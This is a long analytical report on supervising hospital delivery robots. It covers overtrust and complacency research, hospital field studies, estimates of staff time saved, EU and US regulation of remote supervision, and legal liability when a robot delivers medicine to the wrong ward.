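Someone who does notice a problem may be poorly prepared to fix it. Bainbridge explained that physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may have lost them after months of monitoring. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than normal.

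They also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge described operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness. In a presentation published by NASA, researchers link a loss of situation awareness to people's poor responses when automation fails. They argue that more automation helps more when it works but causes greater problems when it fails.

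A porter sent to a stopped robot on 4 East doesn't have half an hour to catch up on what it was doing. He sees a raised arm and an open drawer with one box in it, which might be for this ward or the next. If he closes the drawer and sends the robot on, he may turn a fault that the robot reported correctly into a silent failure.

### Following a robot that has already made mistakes

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people become more careful after seeing a robot fail. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The researchers then filled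 the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot directed people away from the marked exit.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly. Counting other versions of the test, 42 people took part. Robinette told R&D World that 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. This means 11 of the 16 people in the other versions followed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that only mistakes during the emergency deterred people. Even then, some headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

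The sample was small, and most of the volunteers were students. They may have guessed they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the study required it. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. It also notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

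Later work supports parts of the result, but much of it comes from overlapping teams. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in a simulation that people followed a robot more readily when it explained its directions, even if the explanation told them nothing useful. When Wagner wrote his 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, he knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot by another group. That robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees, so overtrust may depend heavily on the set-up.

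*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains that physical experiments of this kind are hard to stage. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, therefore designed a virtual building in which a robot makes two obvious navigation errors and then leads people towards a gunman. The researchers remind participants beforehand that they may leave the robot and use any exit, which addresses a main objection to the 2016 test. Their 2023 paper describes the method but doesn't report how many people followed the robot.

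UC Merced's *Study* describes an experiment that is closer to a decision about medicine. In a simulation of drone strikes, people made a choice, received unreliable advice from a robot and could then change their minds. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. A hurried nurse who is unsure which of two bags the doctor ordered may similarly assume the robot brought the right one.

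### The same robot on different wards

Hospital staff work around a robot for months, which a one-day experiment can't reproduce. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital delivery robot through ethnographic fieldwork (observing and interviewing people at work). The robot was a TUG, according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*. Staff on the post-natal ward loved it, and one called it "my buddy", but people on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying.

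Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker?* gives three reasons why staff on the post-natal unit got on with the robot. Emergencies were rarer there, staff had fewer things to do at once, and a maintenance worker who didn't have to transport patients was always available to load the linen. The robot had the same abilities on both wards, but the wards differed in how much interruption they could tolerate and whether somebody had the job of loading it. A pilot on a calm ward is therefore a poor guide to how the robots will do on a busy one.

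*How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports a worse result from the basement of a Danish hospital that had installed mobile robots in 2016 to pull heavy carts of cutlery for the kitchen. In May 2020 the researchers interviewed 26 employees, observed two robots and had kitchen staff show them their routines.

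Eight of the 16 kitchen workers interviewed did jobs themselves that the robots were supposed to do, because they felt they couldn't rely on the robots. A tablet showed where the robots were but not what they were doing. People left boxes in the hallways without realising that a robot would stop and wait for an obstacle to disappear, sometimes until its battery ran down. The hospital had painted lanes for the robots, but the robots often left these lanes to get around people and objects.

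The porters gained nothing from the robots and had to drive behind them in narrow hallways. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Kitchen staff then couldn't tell whether a cart was late because of a technical fault or because an angry colleague had interfered with the robot. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup concluded that the kitchen workers had become the robots' caretakers, and that a pilot might have revealed these problems.

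The study covered a single hospital, and the researchers found interviewees through other interviewees, so eight out of 16 shouldn't be read as a typical rate. They also didn't measure how much time the robots took up or saved. But the fleet had been in use for four years, so any novelty should have worn off.

Factories have had similar trouble with automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill to workers, who lose status when their job shrinks to monitoring. She also cited an early study that linked stress and poor health to frequent actions that operators couldn't make directly on the controls. Both examples involve process plants, so they are only indirect evidence about mobile robots on a factory floor. Still, the porters in Denmark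 also had little means of directing the machines in their workspace.

The Danish kitchen workers stopped relying on the robots after repeated failures, while Robinette and colleagues' volunteers followed a robot minutes after it failed. These findings are compatible because the kitchen workers had years of experience, no emergency and an easy alternative, pushing the cart themselves. A hospital should therefore expect staff to trust a robot too little in some situations and too much in others, and a high score on a staff survey doesn't mean that they check the right deliveries.

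### Work removed and work moved

A robot that saves a nurse a walk to the laboratory doesn't reduce the staff's total work if a porter spends the same time freeing it from a doorway. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) draws on fieldwork at three Danish hospitals and lists increased staff workload among the main obstacles to working with mobile robots.

Some of this work is easy to predict. Someone must order the delivery, load the robot if it has no arm, keep its route clear and clean it. In a Moscow pilot that began in 2026, staff regularly disinfect the robots' cargo compartments (Hüseynzadə, 2026, *Yandex launches robot couriers in hospitals*). Other work, such as rescuing a stuck robot or phoning three wards to find a missing box, arises only when something goes wrong.

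If each of the invented fleet's 1,200 daily deliveries saves a five-minute walk, the robots save 100 hours a day, not counting the time these new tasks take. The times below are also invented.

| New work | Assumption | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the job on a screen | 10 seconds for each delivery | 3.3 |
| Keeping corridors and lockers clear | 15 minutes on each of 20 wards | 5.0 |
| Answering calls for help | 36 calls of 4 minutes | 2.4 |
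| Scanning each load on arrival | 10 seconds for each delivery | 3.3 |
| Chasing missing deliveries | 2.4 searches of 30 minutes | 1.2 |
| Cleaning and inspecting robots | 30 minutes for each of ten robots | 5.0 |
| All new work | | About 20 |

The net saving is about 80 hours a day. Without arms, the robots would need people to load and unload them. At 30 seconds per loading or unloading, that would take another 20 hours a day and reduce the saving to about 60 hours.

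The saving shrinks much more if staff used to combine deliveries, as porters and nurses often do. If they carried three loads at a time, the 1,200 deliveries replace only 400 walks, which took 33 hours. Robots with arms would then save about 13 hours of staff time a day, while robots without arms would take up 7 hours more than they save. A hospital that counts every robot delivery as a human trip can therefore report a large saving even though its staff lose time.

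The average also doesn't show how the effects differ between staff groups. In this example, nurses would be spared most of the walking, while porters would answer many of the calls and clear the corridors. The Danish porters' sabotage suggests that a hospital should measure the effect on each group separately and give the porters more staff time if their work grows.

### Testing the claims of hours saved

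RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that six robots in the Moscow pilot made over 4,500 deliveries at two hospitals in three months, covering more than 2,000 kilometres and carrying over two tonnes. The city claims they saved medical staff nearly 3,000 hours, or about 40 minutes per delivery.

The 40 minutes are hard to explain, because walking accounts for at most 11 of them. The robots drove about 440 metres per delivery, which a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour would cover in just over 5 minutes, or 11 minutes there and back. If that distance already includes the robots' empty return journeys, the round trip takes only a little over 5 minutes.

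GxP News' *Moscow hospitals introduce Yandex courier robots to deliver medicines and blood samples* (2026) reports that the robots travel between buildings. A nurse making the same trip might also spend time putting on a coat, waiting for a lift or queuing at the laboratory. But the average load weighed about half a kilogram, so a person could easily carry several. If staff used to take three loads at a time, each trip would have to last two hours to produce the claimed saving.

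If each delivery saved only an 11-minute walk, the total saving would be about 800 hours. If staff spend three minutes per delivery loading, unloading and logging in, the saving drops to about 600 hours, before subtracting the training and permanent technical support that the project's head describes. The true figure could be higher if the old trips involved long waits. The city should publish how long trips took before the pilot, how many loads people carried on each trip and whether its estimate subtracts the new work.

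Two other accounts suggest that robots normally save less time per trip. PYMNTS cites a medical assistant in Indiana who made 10 to 15 trips a day to the laboratory and spent at least 90 minutes on them, or 6 to 9 minutes a trip. *Autonomous Mobile Robots in Hospital Logistics* (Fragapane, Hvolby and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that moves about 60 wagons of sterile instruments a day and replaces one full-time employee. Over an eight-hour day, that is 8 minutes a wagon.

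Neither account is independent. The assistant's story comes from a robot company's press release, and Fragapane and colleagues drew partly on case studies from the website of MiR, a robot maker. MiR also made the robots in the Danish basement, so a good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at another.

| Claim | Time per delivery or trip | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
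| Indiana laboratory trips | 6 to 9 minutes | Time spent loading and unloading the robot |
| Wagons of sterile instruments | 8 minutes | Who loads them and frees a stuck robot |
| Moxi, according to AWS | 28 minutes | Whether AWS subtracted time spent helping |
| Moscow pilot | 40 minutes | Almost everything about the counting method |

Ambyon, a Dutch maker of robots used in four hospitals, claims that they save more than one hour per healthcare professional per day, according to IO+'s *A robot that 'makes' time* (2026). The company says that staff spend up to two hours a day fetching medicines, samples and supplies, so the robots would have to eliminate more than half of this work even for staff who spend the full two hours on it.

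On a ward with ten care workers, that means ten hours a day, or 75 trips of 8 minutes. The Moscow robots averaged about eight deliveries a day each. At that rate, the ward would need about nine robots for its ten workers. Ambyon's robots may be far busier, or the hour may apply only to staff who used to do most of the fetching. The company gives no method that would show which is true.

NEURA Robotics makes a smaller claim that a hospital could test more easily. According to PYMNTS, the company projects that one robot moving empty beds can return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care. That is about 3.6 hours a day, or 21 beds if each move takes a person ten minutes. People push beds one at a time, so it is fairly clear how many human trips each robot journey replaces. But the figure is a forecast for a new product, and somebody still has to clear the route and help when a bed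 gets stuck in a lift.

*Can AI-Powered Robots Solve Healthcare's Biggest Workforce Challenges?* (Singh, 2026) describes a model with a larger forecast, in which robots could cover 62% of direct nursing work. The model assumes that every robot in the researchers' catalogue works reliably, but 71.9% were still in the design phase. About 86% performed only one function, so a ward that bought several would also have to store, clean and coordinate them.

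A hospital would probably learn more from measuring its own trips than from any supplier's annual total. For two ordinary weeks before the robots arrive, an observer should time people from when they leave a task until they resume it, and count the loads they carry. After the robots' first few months, the same observer should spend another two ordinary weeks recording all the new work, including that of porters and cleaners.

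### What "keep an eye on it" costs

If managers ask staff who are already in the corridor to keep an eye on the robot instead of setting up a formal system, following that instruction still takes staff time. Looking at a robot for five seconds in every minute of a ten-minute delivery takes 50 seconds. At 1,200 deliveries a day, that adds up to almost 17 hours of staff time, not counting the effort of returning to interrupted tasks.

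Someone who only glances at the robot will miss most brief events. If the arm drops a box and the fall lasts one second, a person who looks for five seconds in each minute has about a one in ten chance of seeing it.

More likely, people will agree to the instruction and then forget it, for the reasons Parasuraman and Manzey describe. It then takes none of their time, but managers wrongly believe that somebody is watching. Nobody in particular has the job, so each person can reasonably assume that a colleague is doing it. Passers-by can still report obvious trouble, such as a spill or a robot blocking a bed, if the robot displays a number to call.

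### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Naming an owner for each task has the best support from field studies. Tornbjerg Eriksen's thesis calls for a clear division of responsibility for the robots and for dedicated support staff, and the post-natal ward had someone who was always there to load the linen. This evidence comes from observations in a few hospitals, and none of the studies compared similar wards with and without an owner. But the remedy takes little effort. The fleet manager can show who loads the robot, who receives the delivery and who rescues the robot, and update the names at each shift change.

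It makes sense to have recipients confirm each delivery by scanning the box rather than pressing a "received" button. A button can easily lead to the mindless logging that Bainbridge described, whereas a nurse must have the box in her hand to scan it. She should also scan it against the prescription before the screen shows what the robot was meant to bring, since people in the UC Merced simulation did better before they heard the robot's advice. People in the Tartu trial were asked to confirm that they had loaded the samples, but the trial didn't measure how many errors this caught.

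A visible status should help staff who, like the Danish kitchen workers, know where a robot is but not what it is doing. The Moscow team is already trying to make delivery status clearer and login simpler. The researchers in NASA's presentation argue that showing people what the automation is doing reduces the problems that follow a failure. But Nayyar and colleagues' result suggests that an explanation can win people's trust without telling them anything. The status should therefore give a nurse something to check and act on, such as "Waiting for the lift, 6 minutes late, antibiotics on board" rather than "Working on it". Bainbridge advises that automatic systems "should fail obviously", so a robot that has abandoned its task should look different from one that has parked.

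Bainbridge thought it a mistake to artificially raise the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Faults that engineers plant during a trial don't have this problem, because they test the robot's monitor rather than the staff. To test whether recipients check their deliveries, the hospital can put a wrong label on a harmless dummy box instead of making the robot misbehave. It should tell staff about these tests in advance, reveal each one straight away and have someone ready to remove any box that nobody questions.

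Planting errors lets the hospital measure what share of errors nurses catch, which it can't easily do any other way. The target for controlled drugs assumed that a nurse's count catches 90% of errors. One planted error a week gives 52 tests a year. If nurses catch all 52, then by the rule of three they probably miss fewer than about 6% of errors. If they catch only 40, the real catch rate is probably closer to 77%, and the hospital should improve the check before relying on it.

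There are strong reasons for staff to practise rescuing robots, though none of these hospital studies tested a training programme. If 60 porters share the 9 daily calls that a remote operator can't resolve, each frees a robot about once a week, which is probably enough to stay familiar with the task. If better software cuts those calls by 90%, each porter frees a robot only about once every two months. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

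She also warned that written procedures can't cover every fault, so drills should teach people how to work out what has happened as well as which buttons to press. Porters could practise both pushing a loaded robot clear and tracing missing deliveries. Night staff need this most because they have the fewest colleagues to ask. A 20-minute drill every three months for all 60 porters would take 80 hours a year, less time than the invented fleet saves in an average day and a half.

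## What the law requires and who answers for harm

Neither the European Union (EU) nor the United States requires a hospital to have someone watch a delivery robot throughout its task, but both can hold the hospital responsible if it checks on the robot too little. The most detailed rules on remote supervision are in the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU.

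### What a remote supervisor must see and control

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising the machinery, and the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. On-call supervision fits this definition, but checking only after the fact doesn't, because nobody would be there to receive an alert.

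Section 3.2.4 of Annex III sets out what the supervisory function must do.

| Subject | Requirement | Consequence for a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| View | The supervisor gets a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning | A dot on a floor plan is probably not enough |
| Alerts | The supervisor learns of unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention | The robot must report a blocked fire door as well as a failed grip |
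| Orders | The supervisor can only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state | Choosing another grip isn't on the list |
| Timing | Orders work only while the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working | A still picture of the locker probably isn't enough to restart the robot |
| Connection | The robot can't operate while the supervisory function is inactive | A network failure may have to stop the fleet |

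These requirements apply "where relevant", a phrase the Regulation doesn't define. A maker that believes its robot needs no supervisory function should explain why in writing. The section also doesn't limit how many robots one supervisor may oversee.

The short list of orders is a problem for support desks that do more than free stuck robots. A remote operator who steers a robot's arm is probably a "driver", because the Regulation's definition includes someone guiding a machine by remote control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the system detects a safety fault or if a regular validation signal fails to arrive. It is less clear whether choosing a grip from a picture counts as driving. A hospital that buys such a service should ask the maker which rules it applied.

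The rule on connections may also conflict with the earlier advice that a robot should drive to a waiting place when the network fails. A strict reading would require the robot to stop at once, perhaps in a fire doorway. A maker could argue that a short drive to safety isn't "operation", since the section is meant to avoid causing other risks. The hospital needs to settle this before it buys the robot, because the answer determines where robots will stand during an outage.

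Under section 3.3, the robot's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives an order remotely. If a supervisor tells a robot in a doorway to move to its waiting place while a child is crouching out of the camera's view, the robot must still detect the child and stop. The supervisor therefore can't have a button that overrides the scanner. If a dirty scanner keeps detecting an obstacle that isn't there, somebody has to walk to the robot and clean the scanner.

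The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the date also given in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint appeal by industry associations. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, a Cypriot newspaper report based on information from the country's labour inspectorate, gives 14 January, which was the date in the original text until the EU corrected it in July 2023. Robots placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 remain under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which has no comparable rules on remote supervision.

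### Whether the AI Act's oversight rules apply

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Neither article applies directly to AI covered by machinery law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 now apply in full to high-risk AI in products covered by that section.

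Article 14 will instead affect makers through machinery law. The European Union made this change to avoid overlaps between the two laws while keeping a consistent level of protection. The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, they must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

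Article 26 isn't on that list, so although makers will have to build robots that a competent person can oversee, this change won't oblige hospitals to appoint that person. Other EU rules already fill part of the gap by requiring employers to assess risks at work and train staff to use equipment.

Many delivery robots may fall outside even the maker's oversight duty. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component, or the machine itself must be an AI system, and the law must also require an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. In the invented fleet, a conventional scanner and safety controller protect people, while a neural network chooses the box and moves the arm. The network could endanger a patient by choosing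 the wrong drug, but that alone wouldn't trigger an outside assessment. EU law may therefore not require human oversight of the network, even when it handles morphine, though it may require oversight of AI that brakes for a pedestrian.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition for complying with the high-risk rules, so a supplier can't take a system out of the high-risk category by promising that a person will supervise it. The Omnibus left medical devices under the full high-risk rules, so if a robot is itself a medical device and its AI is high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 will both apply from 2 August 2028.

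KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the move as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, its practical benefit is that a maker should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that machinery makers will have no equivalent AI-specific duties until the new requirements arrive. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record of why. The confederation is right about the delay, but the example overstates the gap, because from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will require some self-evolving control systems to record their safety-related decisions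 and keep the data for a year.

### Effective oversight of a robot nobody watches

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The Act doesn't define "effective" oversight by how long someone watches a screen. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

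A reasonable test for an unwatched robot is whether someone would learn of a failure in time to prevent harm and have the authority and means to act. In the earlier example, the antibiotics were due at 14:00, so the alert had to come by 13:40. The hospital can check this by timing the response to the planted faults described earlier.

On-call supervision can pass this test for blocked corridors and stalled arms but not for silent failures, such as medicines left in the wrong locker. Even if checking deliveries is the hospital's job, the maker may still have duties, because Article 14 also covers measures that the maker identifies for the user to carry out. Where it applies, a maker could be expected to require recipients to scan every medicine, and to design the robot to report "delivered" only after they do.

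### Workplace safety and voluntary standards in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. That clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation of the clause, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that a feasible remedy was available.

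The clause protects employees, so it applies when a robot pins a porter against a wall but not when it pins a visitor. Visitors and patients rely mainly on negligence and product law. Federal OSHA also doesn't cover state and local government staff, such as county hospital workers, although many states run their own programmes that do.

Voluntary standards for robots matter legally even though no law requires a hospital to follow them. OSHA can cite one as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard and knew how to reduce it. A purchase contract can make one binding. In a lawsuit, following a standard helps the defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although few tugs carried them. A hospital could likewise lose a case even if most other hospitals also skipped the check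 that would have caught the error.

### Medical devices and controlled drugs

Under US law, a machine is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body's structure or function. A robot that carries linen, meals and sealed medicines between rooms is normally not a medical device, because its maker intends it only for transport.

A robot that releases medicine to a patient comes much closer to being a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates "remote medication management systems" as devices. They store a patient's prescribed medicines, release them at the patient's command and record the event. Software that chose a dose or decided which patient should receive it would also raise the question of whether the robot is a device. In deciding, the FDA can use the maker's advertising as evidence of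 intended use. If the robot is a device, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the maker within ten working days about any death the robot may have caused. It must report serious injuries to the maker by the same deadline.

Controlled drugs have their own rules, whatever the robot's status. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) requires registered hospitals to guard against theft, keep complete records and report any theft or significant loss in writing within one business day of discovering it. Hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must also keep these drugs locked in a secure area that only authorised personnel can enter.

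These rules don't prohibit robots, but they make an open tray unacceptable. A hospital could use a locked drawer that the pharmacist closes and a named nurse opens, with the drugs counted at both ends. An arm that opens the locker by itself is harder to fit into a rule about authorised personnel, so the hospital should ask its regulators first. The invented fleet would have about nine silent failures a year involving these drugs, and staff would have to treat each one as a possible loss until they found the box.

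### A drug on the wrong ward

Suppose a nurse on 4 East orders an antibiotic for a patient with a serious blood infection, due at 14:00. At 13:45 the delivery robot stops because it can't read a locker's code, and a remote operator tells it to continue. The robot puts the drug in the locker on 4 West and reports a completed delivery. Nobody on 4 East notices until 18:00, and the patient suffers lasting kidney damage.

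Any claim depends on why the box went to the wrong ward and whether the delay caused the harm. If the infection was resistant to that antibiotic, a dose given on time might have made no difference, and the patient could lose against every defendant.

**The maker.** The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software and updates. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. The defect is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because it must concern safety. The maker could argue that a robot that goes to the wrong ward is unreliable rather than unsafe. That argument is weak if the maker sold the robot to deliver urgent medicines, because a missed dose is then an obvious danger. A court must presume a defect if the patient shows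 that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

The maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a nurse who didn't check, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. In the United States, product liability law varies by state. The patient would probably argue that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as a robot that won't release a box until it reads the right locker code, or that the maker failed to warn users that "delivered" didn't confirm the location. Many states let a jury divide the fault, so the nurse's failure to check could reduce the maker's share.

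**The integrator** is the company that mapped the hospital and connected its lockers. If it assigned 4 East's name to 4 West's locker, the patient could sue it for negligence in the United States and usually under national fault rules in the EU. The EU Directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and product safety law defines what counts as a substantial modification. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines this narrowly as an unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and requires new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Adding an arm to another maker's base might meet that definition, though mislabelling a locker doesn't. According to Politis, an integrator that added an arm in this way would have to repeat the safety certification.

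**The hospital** is probably the easiest party for the patient to sue in both systems. The EU Directive doesn't cover a hospital that merely uses a product, so national rules on medical liability apply. An American patient could sue the hospital for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as choosing a poor system of checks. Public hospitals may have partial immunity.

American judges sometimes assess negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

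B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose scanning a box takes a nurse 10 seconds, at a cost of $60 an hour. B is then about 17 cents. If one delivery in 500 fails silently and one in 100 of those failures does $100,000 of harm, P × L is $2, so failing to scan medicines would be hard to defend. A failed linen delivery costs about ten minutes of work, or $10, so P × L is only 2 cents. Leaving linen unscanned would be reasonable.

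**The remote operator.** The operator's employer would normally answer for a careless decision. The EU Directive covers digital services that a product needs to function, but it probably doesn't cover a person's judgement at a support desk, so national negligence law would apply. In either system, the outcome depends on what the screen showed. An operator who saw "4 West" and pressed "continue" made a mistake. If the screen showed only an unreadable label, the fault probably lies with whoever designed the display or allowed the operator to continue without identifying the locker. A contract may decide whether the hospital or the supplier ultimately pays, but it can't remove the patient's claim.

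The nurse is unlikely to be negligent for choosing the correct ward and walking away if the hospital told staff to work that way. Missing the 14:00 dose is harder to excuse, because a nurse must give medicines on time whatever the delivery log shows. The employer usually pays for such mistakes, though an American patient can also sue the nurse, and a licensing board may investigate her. The hospital's legal position is weaker if it gave her too many patients or told her to rely on the "delivered" message, because such conditions predictably lead to complacency.

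### The logs that would decide the case

Each possible cause leaves different evidence.

| Question | Record | Who may be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did the nurse choose 4 East? | The order, her login and the read-back she confirmed | The nurse or the hospital |
| Which locker did the map call 4 East? | The map's version and history of changes | The integrator or the facilities team |
| What did the robot detect when it released the box? | Position, code scans, pictures and software version | The maker |
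| What did the remote operator see and order? | A recording of the session and the number of calls waiting | The support desk |
| When could staff have noticed? | Locker scans and the patient's medication record | The hospital |

The software version matters because an update may have introduced the fault. The hospital should also synchronise the clocks on every system and check them regularly. If the locker's clock runs five minutes behind the robot's, the records may wrongly show that somebody opened the locker before the box arrived.

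The logs that machinery law requires won't be enough to establish who answers for harm. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article, explains that machines marketed from 20 January 2027 must collect evidence of every intervention, authorised or not, in the software they need to operate safely. This evidence could show that someone changed the scanner's settings, but it wouldn't explain why the robot sent a drug to the wrong ward if nobody had touched that software.

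Much of the evidence may be on the maker's servers. Under the EU Directive, a patient with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure, and a maker that doesn't comply faces a presumption that its product was defective. American courts can also order disclosure, and the federal rules let them penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. They can impose the harshest penalties only if the party meant to deprive the other side of that evidence. The hospital's contract should give it direct access to the logs, so that it can investigate without the maker's permission.

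A system that overwrites its logs after 30 days could destroy the evidence before the patient finds a lawyer. The EU Directive generally gives the patient three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with a limit of ten years after the product went on the market. Storage is unlikely to prevent the hospital from keeping records that long. If the invented fleet keeps five half-megabyte pictures of each delivery, its 1,200 daily deliveries produce 3 gigabytes a day, or about 1.1 terabytes a year. Privacy law is a stronger reason to limit what the hospital keeps, so the robot should photograph the box and locker but not patients.

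After a serious incident, staff should suspend automatic deletion of records and take the robot out of service before the next update replaces the software it was running during the delivery.
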